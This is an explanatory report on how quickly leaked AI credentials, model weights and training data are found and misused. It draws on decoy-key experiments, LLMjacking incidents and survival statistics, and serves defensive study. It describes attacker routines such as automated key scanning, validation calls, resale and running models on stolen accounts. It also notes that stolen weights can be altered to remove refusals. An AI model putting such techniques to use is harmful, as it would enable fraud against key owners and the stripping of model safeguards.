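# Measuring how quickly leaked AI model weights and training data are found and exploited

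## What leaks, and which moments can be timed

A trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can copy them. The same is true of the model's training data and of the keys and passwords that protect both. When any of these leaks, defenders want to know how long it is exposed before an outsider finds it, and how long before someone misuses it. Researchers estimate these times by planting fake assets and waiting, running imitation servers, applying the statistics of waiting times, and reconstructing real leaks.

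The delay between a leak and its exploitation determines which defences are worth having. Experiments with planted keys have recorded delays of minutes. At that speed, an engineer who reads the alert the next morning is too late, and only software that cancels the key automatically could act in time. A delay of several weeks would leave time for a proper investigation. Model weights are a harder problem because a company can't cancel a leaked file as it can a key.

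### Weights, data and keys

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large model has billions of them, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer and alter it, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

Training data are the texts, images, code and recorded conversations that a model learns from. A thief may want them for the private information they contain, or to train a rival model.

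*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes credentials, known in the industry as "secrets", as confidential pieces of information that give people or programs access. The most common credential in AI is the API key, a string of characters that a program sends with every request so that the provider knows which account to charge. A storage key lets its holder download stored weights or data. An inference key only lets its holder query a model running on the provider's machines, so the weights stay there. Much of the evidence on timing concerns inference keys.

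A single series of break-ins in the autumn of 2026 affected all three assets. On 6 October Fireworks AI, a company that runs open AI models for other firms, found an outsider using its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, the company mentioned customers' stored keys and tokens and reported no evidence of access to models or datasets, according to David (2026), *Fireworks AI Breach*. On 9 November it said the breach had also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers, as quoted by Claims Journal in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete models" could mean unfinished models or parts of a finished file. A Chinese summary, 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, takes it to mean unfinished models, which would fit because customers train models on the company's machines.

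One leaked asset can also expose another. David reports that a stolen key, which the programming-tool maker Cursor had issued to Fireworks, opened a store of records of coding agents at work. Those records contained more credentials, unredacted, which led to a tampered extension that Cursor's marketplace cache served for about 11 hours on 29 October. Anyone timing such a case has to decide which exposure to measure from.

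### How they get out

Accidental publication is the simplest route. A programmer uploads code to a public site with a key still in it, an administrator sets a storage folder to public, or somebody installs a model server without turning on password protection. Outsiders look for such mistakes. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists unprotected model servers and hastily deployed internal test systems among the targets of one automated attack tool. An open server does not necessarily give away the weights, but it does let strangers use the model. The upload or change of setting usually carries a date, which makes this route well suited to a study of timing.

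The time of exposure is rarely known in a theft, because an intruder may have been inside for weeks before anyone notices. David writes that Fireworks has not said how the attacker first obtained its internal credentials. So 6 October is when the company noticed, and the exposure happened at some unknown time before that.

The remaining route is a leak by someone who holds a copy legitimately. Meta's LLaMA model leaked this way in 2023, after the company shared the weights with outside researchers. Employees can also be the source. In April 2026, US senators asked AI companies how many people have "direct or indirect privileged access to model weights", in letters published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The letter to Amazon's chief executive also asked how the company vets and monitors staff with privileged access, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*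 (2026). If the person leaking the file posts it on a forum, the time until others find it can be measured from the date of the post. If they hand it to a single buyer, the buyer finds and copies it at the same moment, so there is no interval to measure.

### The five moments

Between a leak and its consequences lie five moments:

1. **Exposure**: the asset becomes reachable by someone not authorised to have it. Every waiting time counts from here.
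2. **Discovery**: an unauthorised party locates the asset for the first time, whether or not anyone records it.
3. **Retrieval**: someone copies the asset to a place its owner does not control.
4. **Validation**: someone tests whether the asset works, for example with one harmless call on a leaked key.
5. **Exploitation**: the finder uses the asset for his own ends. Where the use is harmful or forbidden, the word is misuse.

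The steps don't always happen in this order. An intruder who copies a whole folder retrieves the key inside it before knowing it is there. Different people can also carry out different steps. Google's threat analysts, cited by Greig, describe groups that break in and then hand the access over to others, who resell it.

*Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (Infobae, 2026) reports findings by Wiz, a cloud-security company, on two firms whose keys thieves had taken from a hosting platform. In both cases the first unauthorised activity came 30 minutes after the thieves had reached the credentials. It was a single query to validate the key, sent from a home internet address that tried the keys of several organisations at once. For the next few days the first key received between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. On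 the fourth day, thieves began using it to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for access to AI models. Some 90% of the calls succeeded, and they continued until the firm fixed the problem. The second key, which had restrictions, surfaced after seven days in what looked like a resale group. One address then made roughly 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of them successful.

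Someone validated the first key after thirty minutes, but it took more than a hundred times as long for anyone to exploit it. A study that reports only the first call on a key measures the time to validation, and a defender who reads that as the time to misuse will think the damage came sooner than it did. The time to validation still matters a good deal, because a key that its owner cancels after the test call but before the fourth day is of little use to the thief.

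Wiz counted the 30 minutes from when the thieves reached the credentials, which is closer to retrieval than to exposure. A capable intruder may have been able to reach the keys much earlier. There are also only two cases, and both ended in heavy abuse, so they cannot show how many keys from the same thefts were never used.

Wiz could reconstruct all this because a key works only when its holder sends it to the company that issued it. That company's server checks the key, does the work and bills an account, so each use produces a log entry with a time and an address, and usually a charge. The industry term for running models on someone else's account is LLMjacking. Greig reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The misuse was logged from the first call, but at some organisations the charges reached $1 million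 before anyone revoked the access.

The earlier steps, finding and copying a key, leave much less evidence. A key is a few dozen characters long, so a person who sees one on a public page can write it down without leaving any record that distinguishes them from other visitors.

With a weights file the situation is almost reversed, because its owner can have a better record than the owner of a key up to the end of the download. Suppose a developer leaves a storage folder open containing a 70-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the file is 140 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The change that opened the folder can be dated. If the storage service keeps access logs, they show the request that listed the folder's contents (discovery) and then the long transfer (retrieval). A transfer of that size may also stand out in the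 network traffic.

After that, the finder can load the file on his own hardware, test it and use it as he likes without any message reaching the developer. The same is true of anyone he gives a copy to. CBS News compares this with a closed model, noting that Anthropic could ban and report accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" in part because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. If those users had run the weights themselves, the company would have had no requests to inspect.

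The owner of leaked weights also can't revoke them, the remedy that ended the first of Wiz's two cases. The maker of a closed model can patch it, monitor it and switch it off, as NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* observes, but can do none of this to a copy in other hands. This loss of control both helps and hinders measurement. When a key leaks, the owner often revokes it before any misuse has happened, so the researcher never learns how long the thief would have taken. When weights leak, the owner can't cut the wait short, but the researcher also has no signal of when misuse begins.

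Training data fall in between. Retrieving them leaves the same storage logs as retrieving a weights file, and a thief who trains a model on them in private is just as hard to detect. But data can contain things that leave traces when used, as happened when someone tried the credentials in Cursor's records.

Much about the Fireworks case remains guesswork even after professional investigators examined it. The company discovered the intrusion 34 days before it stated that weights were among the things affected. David writes that the attacker "reached" the weights, which may mean only that they had access, while Greig writes that the hackers stole data. Only theft counts as retrieval in the sense used here. Fireworks also cannot tell from its own logs whether someone is now running the incomplete weights on a rented machine.

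### Planted decoys and real leaks

Because real leaks are poorly recorded, researchers often create their own leaks using decoys. A decoy is a false or worthless asset planted to record its use. A honeytoken is a piece of decoy data, such as a key, a customer record or a document, that raises an alert when anybody uses it. A honeypot is a decoy system that imitates a real service and records what visitors do to it.

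Symantec, a security company, ran a honeypot in the summer of 2026 that posed as an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security reports that the honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find out which models were available, use stolen keys, or find exposed configuration files. One group of attackers mistook the decoy for a live model and sent it their complete working instructions.

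The main advantage of a decoy is that the researcher chooses when and where to expose it, so the exact time of exposure is known. Because no one has a legitimate reason to access it, any contact is suspicious, though it may come from a curious passer-by or another researcher's scanner. A researcher can also plant a hundred copies and vary one condition at a time.

A decoy cannot show the later stages of an attack. Symantec's honeypot captured a script for installing mining software and rightly did not run it, so the attack stopped there. Similarly, a key that grants no access cannot yield hundreds of thousands of successful calls. The result also depends on where the researcher put the decoy and how convincing it looked.

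A real leak exposes a real asset and plays out in full, which is why the Wiz cases extend to resale. But its start time is often a guess, nobody can repeat it, and researchers hear only of leaks that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

### The shortage of known weight thefts

Known leaks of frontier weights, meaning those of the most capable models, are rare. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights illegally, and for an account of their defences. Alper's Reuters report on the letters, titled *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* in its French version, notes few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights.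 The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

Alper contrasts this with the many reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of Chinese firms "extracting" their models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Extraction copies some of a model's behaviour but not its weights, and the developer's staff can count the questions because they pass through its servers. Extraction is therefore not a weight leak, and data on it don't measure how fast a leaked file would spread.

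According to Infobae, Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, and in several of these incidents the attackers were after keys to AI models.

Few thefts of weights are known, perhaps because few happen, because companies don't notice them, or because companies notice and keep quiet. Full answers to Khanna's letters would help show whether companies are keeping quiet, but wouldn't reveal thefts they had missed. The Fireworks case is a reason for some caution about early assurances, since a count of weight thefts based on the first bulletin would have left it out. It adds little to the count of frontier thefts, because Fireworks runs open models and the affected files belonged to its customers.

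Most of the timing evidence therefore comes from other assets, mainly inference keys, and each result may apply only partly to weights. The speed of discovery may apply in cases where the automated scanners that look for keys would also find an open storage folder. The delay between retrieval and use is a weaker guide, because a thief can test a key with one short request but needs suitable hardware to run a large model. The motives also differ. The thieves in the Wiz cases ran up bills of more than $100,000 at list prices, and they could hardly have hidden this use, since every call went through the issuer. Khanna fears that a government would take the weights to erase a rival's lead. Such a thief could run the model entirely on its own machines and would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

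## Decoy credentials and the first use of a leaked key

Most timing experiments with leaked keys use access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Each key consists of an identifier and a secret, and anyone who has both can use the owner's account within any limits the owner has set. With an unrestricted key, a thief can rent powerful machines at the owner's expense, for example to mine cryptocurrency. Every identifier begins with the same four letters, so a simple program can find keys among millions of files.

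### The standard experiment

In *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (2018), Bourke and Grzelak, who worked in security at Atlassian, described a design that later studies have largely followed. Their program, SPACECRAB, creates an AWS key with a policy that forbids every action on every resource, and records where the key will be published. The researcher publishes the key there and records the time. Anyone who tries the key gets an error message, but AWS logs the attempt. SPACECRAB searches the logs for its keys and sends an alert that lists where the key was published, the caller's IP address and software, and the action attempted. After a set period, the researcher deletes the keys and counts those that nobody tried.

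The log begins when someone first tests the key, so somebody may have found it long before. A key with no permissions also stops every attack at the first refusal. Most of Atlassian's visitors tried one or two actions and left. In *Profiling the abuse of exposed secrets in public repositories*, Mouw (2020) gave his keys permission to read an account's settings. When a first call succeeded, automated tools sometimes went further, making 1,076 attempts in total to start new machines. A key with more permissions shows more of the attack but exposes the researcher to a larger bill.

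To compare places, a researcher should plant each key in only one of them, so that any use of the key identifies the place. Each place also needs many keys. Atlassian found that visitors to one website used 9% of the keys planted there. A researcher who plants a single key on such a site has a 91% chance of seeing no activity, and may conclude that nobody is looking.

The researcher should also randomize where and when each key is published. Attackers may be busier at some hours, so someone who always publishes on one site in the morning and on another at night could mistake the effect of the hour for that of the site. Some keys should stay unpublished as controls. A recorded call using one of them would mean either that keys were escaping by another route, perhaps through the researcher's own computer, or that the researcher's software was raising false alarms. Neither Bourke and Grzelak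 nor Mouw mentions any unpublished keys.

### First use on GitHub

Atlassian's test is still one of the larger ones. For about a week, Bourke and Grzelak published keys every half hour on a code-hosting site and on a paste site, where people share snippets of text. Neither site is named in their paper, and no total is given, but publishing every half hour for a week comes to more than 300 rounds. Mouw identifies the sites as GitHub, together with its snippet service Gist, and Pastebin. Visitors to the code site used 82% of the keys, each 30 minutes after publication, give or take 15 seconds. Visitors to the paste site tried 9%, after waits of 12 to about 48 hours.

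A spread of 15 seconds is strangely narrow. Around the same time, Meli, McNiece and Reaves measured how long GitHub's search service took to list a new file. They found a median of 20 seconds (*How Bad Can It Git?*, 2019), far less than the half hour Bourke and Grzelak suspected. Two programs running on the same schedule might explain the figure better. Meli and colleagues could run their full set of searches for keys every half hour from one ordinary GitHub account. If an attacker's program did the same on the hour and the half-hour, and Atlassian's program published keys at those times, each search would just miss the newest key and find it in the next round. The 30-minute delay would then result from the experiment's schedule, and keys published at random times would have waited about 15 minutes on average. This is conjecture, and Bourke and Grzelak's paper has no data to settle it, but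 publishing the keys at random times would have settled it.

The paste site displayed a count of page views, which gave rare evidence of what happens before the first call. Each paste collected about 60 views within minutes and then hardly any for weeks. Bourke and Grzelak infer that somebody almost certainly recorded the keys at once and waited hours or days to use them. The views don't prove that anyone had noticed a key, since a crawler that copies every new paste would also add to the count. Still, the time to first use on that site could be far longer than the time to retrieval.

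Two years later, a headline gave the time as one minute instead of half an hour. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports an experiment by the company's own researchers. Paul Bischoff wrote the report, according to *it takes hackers 1 minute to find and abuse credentials exposed* (2020), a notice on DataBreaches.net. The first attack that Comparitech logged was a request for a list of servers and users, and it was over within four minutes of exposure. The researchers then published a key with more permissions, and within a minute it drew more than 1,000 requests to start machines. Calls came from 547 internet addresses, mostly in the first hour.

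Comparitech's report mentions "multiple accounts" but doesn't give the number of keys, so the one-minute time could be typical or the fastest of many. The report also describes the first account as having no permissions and, in the next sentence, as having full access to Amazon's server-rental service, so it's unclear which kind of key was attacked first.

In a small study, Mouw, a student at the University of Amsterdam, ran two experiments on the code-sharing sites GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and SourceForge. In the first, he published two decoy credentials per site in each of ten rounds, five lasting two hours and five about a day. Outsiders used 4 of the 20 decoys on GitHub, the earliest after 45 minutes, and 1 of the 20 on SourceForge after more than two days.

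In his second experiment, he opened five new accounts on each site, published two keys from each account, and left every key active for 72 hours. Outsiders used all ten keys on GitHub and none of the thirty elsewhere. The earliest use came within 15 minutes in four of the five GitHub accounts, the fastest after 2 minutes 56 seconds. In the fifth it came after 14 hours 45 minutes, so summarizing the result as "within minutes" would leave out the slowest case.

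Mouw suspects that the format explains the difference between his two runs. He first buried the keys in a large upload of code, then for the second run uploaded them separately, in the format that AWS uses. But he also changed the accounts, the length of exposure and how he handled the restrictions that AWS puts on leaked keys, so his results can't show which change was responsible.

In 2023, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers can miss a leaked key because of its format. In *CloudKeys in the Air*, the researchers first published keys in Base64, a common encoding that rewrites data as ordinary letters and digits, and no attacker found them. They then published keys in plain text, hidden in an earlier version of a file, and one group used them within five minutes. The group's software made more than 400 calls in seven minutes.

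The group also kept a blocklist. An AWS key can be traced to the account that issued it, and the attackers appeared to ignore accounts that repeatedly leaked keys, so Unit 42 had to create a new account for every round. Blocking could also bias cheaper experiments that use Canarytokens, a free service from Thinkst that issues decoy keys from its own AWS accounts. If attackers had blocked those accounts, they would ignore the decoys, and the researcher would underestimate how quickly or how often a real key would be used.

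Later studies also found delays of only minutes. Clutch Security's 2024 experiment found that keys leaked on GitHub were first used within a few minutes, according to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024). Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), a study of 75 keys, found that six minutes passed before any activity after a private repository became public. These studies support Atlassian's finding that software searches for keys around the clock, but its half-hour figure is now out of date.

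Some of the earliest calls made with a decoy key may come from AWS. GitHub scans new uploads for anything that resembles a key and passes it to the company that issued it. Noah Pack, who published decoy keys there, says in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.6.24* (2024) that the first attempt to use them came from AWS, almost before he could have refreshed the page. A study that counts this call as an attack will report an attack within seconds. Such a call cannot explain Comparitech's one-minute result, though, because AWS would have no reason to request a thousand machines.

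### Keys that open AI models

Since 2024 researchers have also planted keys that appear to give access to paid AI models. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra reports that researchers at the security company Entro published working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit, and that the first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average and after 9 minutes at the fastest. One visitor checked how much the account was spending, probably to judge what it was worth. Another made nine calls from a web browser to see which AI models were available. Hundreds of attempts to run a model followed, but none could succeed because Entro had restricted the keys.

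Cabra contrasts these "fully functional" keys with ordinary decoys, but the difference is one of degree. Requests made with Entro's keys could return information about the account, while all requests made with Atlassian's were denied, and neither kind of key could be used to generate text. The 17 minutes is the time to the first exploratory call. Entro gives no time for the first attempt to run a model, which would be the closest measure of time to exploitation.

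The average is also hard to interpret because Cabra doesn't give the number of keys or separate the three sites. In Clutch's experiment, attackers first used keys posted on Reddit after one to five days. If Entro had planted three keys and one had gone unused for a day, the average would have been at least eight hours. So either attackers found Entro's Reddit keys far sooner than Clutch's, or the average leaves out keys that went unused for longer.

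Permiso, another security company, had investigated several thefts of access to Amazon's Bedrock and found that none of the victims had turned on prompt logging. It therefore leaked a test key of its own on GitHub with full logging. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that within minutes someone had taken the key and used it for a service offering sexual chats with AI characters. SC Media, however, reports that attempts on the account began within minutes but heavy use of the models began only about 40 days after the leak, with more than 75,000 prompts.

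The two accounts are compatible if somebody tested the key immediately and the chat service began sending its traffic much later. The thefts that Wiz investigated followed this pattern, with a test after half an hour and heavy use on the fourth day. Permiso's result comes from a single key, so 40 days can't be taken as the usual delay. But it does show that a 72-hour experiment like Mouw's can record the first call and miss nearly all the misuse.

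### Where the key is published

Where a key was published affected the time to its first use more than anything else these studies varied, with results ranging from about a minute to no use at all. Clutch tried the widest range of places, including the package registries npm and PyPI, where programmers download ready-made components, and Docker Hub, where they download complete software environments. Idan Ben Ari of Cybenari, named as the author by the security newsletter tl;dr sec, put one Canarytoken in each of thirteen places, except Pastebin, where he put two. prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?* is a translated copy of his account, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists his fastest times.

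| Place | Clutch, as told by Help Net Security | Ben Ari, as told by ThreatDown and prog.world | Other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | minutes | 127 seconds | Mouw, second run: 10 of 10 keys used |
| GitLab | 1 to 5 days | no use | Mouw, second run: 0 of 10 in 72 hours |
| npm | no use | under 60 seconds | |
| PyPI | hours | 119 seconds | |
| Docker Hub | minutes | 6.9 days | |
| Pastebin | hours | 50 minutes | Bourke and Grzelak: 9% used, after 12 to about 48 hours |
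| JSFiddle (code snippets) | 1 to 5 days | no use | |
| Stack Overflow, Quora, Reddit | 1 to 5 days | not tested | |

All of these studies found quick use on GitHub and slow use, or none, on GitLab. Mouw suggests this is because GitHub was easier to search. An ordinary user could request up to 100 search results at a time, 5,000 times an hour, enough to go through 500,000 uploads an hour. GitLab's free search required the user to name a project first, Bitbucket's appeared to have a similar limit, and SourceForge had no comparable search. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024), which describes one key that went unused on GitLab for a week, adds that GitHub publishes a live feed of public activity and that thieves go where most of the victims are.

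Mouw's result makes a high rate of discovery on GitLab unlikely, but doesn't rule out a moderate one. If outsiders found a quarter of all keys there within three days, all ten keys in a test like Mouw's would still go undiscovered about 6% of the time. The result is also consistent with Clutch's range of one to five days to first use, since some of those uses may have come after the 72 hours that Mouw's test covered.

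A slower first use doesn't necessarily make a leak less harmful. On GitHub, attackers compete with GitHub and AWS to find leaked keys. Unit 42 saw AWS restrict a leaked key within two minutes, and its researchers had to remove the restrictions to observe the attack. GitLab also offers scanning, but leaves it off by default. Once ramimac.me's author had switched it on, AWS restricted a new key 22 seconds after publication. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked secrets, estimates that AWS keys on GitHub are roughly four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket. A key leaked on GitLab probably takes longer to be found, but also stays usable longer.

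Clutch and Ben Ari got almost opposite results for npm and Docker Hub. Ben Ari suggests one reason to doubt his own fast times on the registries. He believes legitimate services automatically download and run every new package, so a package that contains a key may use it without any thief being involved. He did see one internet address repeatedly use keys from both npm and PyPI, which he attributes to an attacker. Clutch's unused npm key may have been in a file that no such service ran. Chance could also explain the disagreement, since Ben Ari placed only one key in each location and Clutch did not publish how many it placed.

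Mirror sites copy packages from registries automatically, whether or not anyone has noticed a leaked key in them. Truffle Security's *mirror mirror on the wall secrets leaked from repos all* describes a developer who withdrew an npm package containing a company database and an AWS key, but mirror sites around the world had already copied it.

Places without a public listing drew the least attention. Ben Ari put one key in a public storage folder at Amazon and another at Google, and nobody used either until he posted the folders' addresses elsewhere. A key in a file on his web server also went unused, even though he had named the file in the site's instructions for crawlers. It was first used about two days after he moved it to the site's top folder. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which published Pack's experiment, reports that keys on a website were tested only after days, while those on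 GitHub were tested within minutes.

The storage folders are the closest these experiments come to a leak of model weights, since a developer may well leave weights in such a folder. The result suggests that an unlisted folder can stay unnoticed for some time, but it is based on two keys and measures only whether someone used them. Ben Ari's data would not show a visitor who copied everything in the folder and ignored the key. If the folder had held weights, the damage would have been done once the visitor copied them.

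### Sellers and small samples

Several of these studies come from companies that sell protection against the danger they measure. Clutch and Entro sell platforms for managing the credentials that programs use, and Palo Alto Networks sells a tool that finds secrets in code. Atlassian gave SPACECRAB away for free, and Mouw had no product to sell. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that vendors' publications often mix their own measurements with peer-reviewed research. None of the planted-key experiments described here has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

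A company's commercial interest can influence which figures it publicises, though it doesn't make them false. Clutch Security (2024) announced in its press release that attackers exploited secrets "within seconds" on busy platforms, whereas Help Net Security's account of the same research gives a few minutes for the fastest places. The company also claims that replacing keys regularly fails as a defence, because keys that it replaced every hour and leaked again were compromised at the same rate. But an owner would normally keep the replacement secret. On Reddit and GitLab, where first use took at least a day, a leaked key that was replaced hourly would have stopped working before anyone used it.

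The sample sizes are a more serious weakness. Comparitech, Unit 42 and Entro don't report how many keys they planted, and neither does Clutch in its press release. Ben Ari's comparison used one key in nearly every place, and Permiso used only one key in total. According to ramimac.me, which lists eleven other posts about deliberately leaked AWS keys between 2020 and 2024, most of them used GitHub. There is therefore more evidence about GitHub, where first use comes fastest, than about any other place, so averaging the published times would underestimate the time to first use for leaks in general.

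### Search speed and attackers' speed

In the most careful study in this field, Meli and colleagues searched GitHub for nearly six months in 2017 and 2018, and also searched a snapshot of its open-source projects. They found about 200,000 different keys and other secrets. A part of their paper titled "Time to Discovery" reports a median of 20 seconds, with a range from half a second to just over four minutes. These figures don't measure how quickly attackers find a key, although a reader who knows the decoy experiments could easily think they do.

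The researchers measured how quickly they could find their own text. Once a minute for 24 hours, they uploaded a known string to a known GitHub project, then queried GitHub's search service continuously and timed how long the string took to appear. No attacker took part, and the string didn't need to be a key. The test was well designed for its purpose, which was to learn whether the researchers' searches could catch secrets before the owners removed them.

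For an attacker who relies on the same search service, the wait before first use has three parts: the delay until the service lists the file, the time until the attacker next searches, and the time between finding the key and trying it. Meli and colleagues measured the first. Someone who searches every half hour adds 15 minutes on average, and someone who collects keys to sell may add days. The 20 seconds isn't a minimum, because an attacker can watch GitHub's live feed instead of its search service.

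The figure shows how soon a diligent searcher could have obtained the key, but it doesn't measure how many leaked keys anyone uses, or when. It does mean that a defender who publishes a key by mistake can't count on deleting it before anyone could see it.

The same paper reports that owners had removed about 6% of the secrets an hour after the researchers found them, 12% after a day and 19% after 16 days, leaving 81% available to attackers. Even owners who deleted a secret but kept the project left the secret in the project's history, where anyone could look it up.

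None of this shows that the keys still worked. Meli and colleagues never tried a key, for ethical reasons, and they call a secret "valid" if it has the right form. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* says they observed that many credentials "remained valid long after commit" (the upload), but they observed only that the credentials remained visible.

In August 2026 Truffle Security reported on leaked AWS keys from code sites, package registries and public datasets. The keys had a median age of five years. Its researchers rechecked 10,616 complete keys, and 9,308 still opened an account, according to eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active*. The article adds that the research doesn't establish that attackers used the keys.

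Leaked keys can survive for years even though decoys attract a visitor in minutes, which is hard to explain unless many visitors test a key and do nothing noticeable with it. The surviving keys are also a biased sample. When a thief runs up a large bill, the owner usually finds out and cancels the key, which removes it from the count of working keys. The share of live keys can therefore be high even if there has been a lot of misuse, and Truffle's count can't distinguish keys that nobody ever tried from keys that somebody has been using quietly.

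## Estimating a time when many decoys are never touched

The one-minute figure in Comparitech's headline means that somebody used at least one key that quickly. The company published neither a median nor the share of keys that went unused, so the figure can't be used to estimate how soon someone is likely to use the next leaked key.

The shortest time to first use in an experiment depends partly on how many keys the researcher plants. Suppose attackers have the same small chance of using any given key in each minute, and the average time before a key is first used is an hour. If a researcher plants 60 keys and the times are independent, the earliest use will come after about one minute on average. With 600 keys it will come after about six seconds, even though the attackers are no faster.

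The typical time can be much longer than the shortest. When Meli and colleagues timed their own searches, the median was forty times the minimum.

Averaging the waits of the used keys leaves out the keys that nobody used, which were 91% of the total on Atlassian's paste site. The unused keys' waits were longer than the study, but nobody knows by how much.

### The share still unused

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when a trial ends while many patients are still alive. They estimate the survival function S(t), which *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) defines as the probability that the event has not happened up to time t. For decoys, S(t) is the share still unused at time t after exposure. It starts at 1 and drops whenever somebody uses a decoy for the first time.

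The median wait is the time at which S(t) falls to one half. On Atlassian's code site, the curve dropped to 0.18 at about 30 minutes, so that was the median. On the paste site, it never fell below 0.91, so the study could not report a median, even with precise times for the few keys that were tried.

A decoy that is still unused when the study ends is right-censored, meaning that its wait exceeds a known length. Leaving such decoys out would keep only the fast cases. Dividing the number of used decoys by the number planted can also give the wrong answer. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher, 2025) points out that this proportion estimates the probability of an *observed* event, which is smaller than the probability of an event. If logging fails for half the decoys after five minutes, the study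 can't record their use at minute ten, but they still count in the denominator.

With interval censoring, the researcher knows only that the event happened between two checks. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) looked for working credentials in nine snapshots from the HTTP Archive, a historical record of web pages. If a credential was in one snapshot but not the next, it disappeared at some unknown time between them. The average exposure was 12 months and the longest was 60. The disappearance may not mark when the credential stopped working, because a developer may have revoked it but left it on the page.

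A researcher who searches for copies of leaked weights or data once a week would not know exactly when each copy was posted. If a copy first turns up in the second search, someone posted it between day 7 and day 14, and recording day 14 would overstate the wait. Decoy keys seldom have this problem, since the issuer's log records the time of each call. Turnbull's estimator handles such intervals through repeated rounds of calculation. *Nonparametric Estimation of Transition Intensities in Interval‐Censored Markov Multistate Models Without Loops* warns that guessing the missing times, or ignoring the intervals, can bias the result.

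For right-censored data the usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all times tᵢ ≤ t at which somebody used a decoy

The symbol ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. The number of decoys first used at time tᵢ is dᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still unused and under observation just before then. Each term is therefore the share of those nᵢ decoys that stay unused at tᵢ. A censored decoy counts in nᵢ until the researcher can no longer observe it. The method assumes that decoys that drop out this way would have stayed unused about as long as those that remain under observation.

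### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher plants ten keys at the same moment and watches them for an hour. Outsiders use three of them, at 4, 6 and 9 minutes. The issuer revokes two others, at 5 and 7 minutes. The remaining five are still unused at minute 60.

| Minute | Event | Keys at risk just before | Kaplan–Meier: share unused | Share used, with revocation as a competing event |
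|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | use | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | revocation | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | use | 8 | 78.8% | 20% |
| 7 | revocation | 7 | 78.8% | 20% |
| 9 | use | 6 | 65.6% | 30% |
| 60 | end of study | 5 | 65.6% | 30% |

Outsiders use one of ten keys at minute 4, so the first factor is 9/10. By minute 6 only eight keys are at risk, because one has been used and one revoked. Outsiders use one of the eight, so the next factor is 7/8. At minute 9 they use one of the six keys still at risk, so the last factor is 5/6. The product of the three factors is 0.656, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate is that outsiders use about 34% of keys by minute 9.

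The three used keys waited an average of 6.3 minutes. That figure alone would mislead a manager about how long leaked keys last, because an estimated two thirds of keys would last the whole hour. The median is not reached, since fewer than half of the keys are used within the hour. The researcher can still report that a quarter of keys are gone by minute 9, or that a key stays unused for an average of about 42 minutes of the first hour, which is the area under the curve.

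The 34% estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only ten keys. One common approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

### When the issuer revokes a key first

Nobody can use a revoked key, so revocation is a competing event, one that prevents the event being timed from happening. Kaplan–Meier treats the two revoked keys as if the researcher had only lost sight of them. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the difference with patients who had Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that can lead to blood cancer. One patient was alive and free of cancer when last seen at 509 months, and another died without cancer at 522 months. Kaplan–Meier enters both as censored, though only the living patient could still develop the cancer.

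In their alternative, the researcher first calculates the share of keys that have been neither used nor revoked. At each use, she multiplies that share by the fraction of at-risk keys used at that moment and adds the result to a running total. In the example, 60% of the keys have been neither used nor revoked just before minute 9. One of the six at-risk keys is then used, which adds one-sixth of 60%, or 10 percentage points, and brings the total to 30%.

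This is three keys out of ten, because the researcher followed every key until somebody used it, the issuer revoked it or the hour ended. If the issuer had revoked no keys and her logging had instead failed for those two keys at minutes 5 and 7, three out of ten would have been too low and 34% would have been the better estimate.

The 30% is the share of keys that outsiders use when the issuer revokes some of them, and the 34% is the share they would use if nobody revoked any. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) calls the first kind of risk "without elimination of competing events" and the second "under elimination". A company whose keys are automatically revoked in the same way should plan with 30%.

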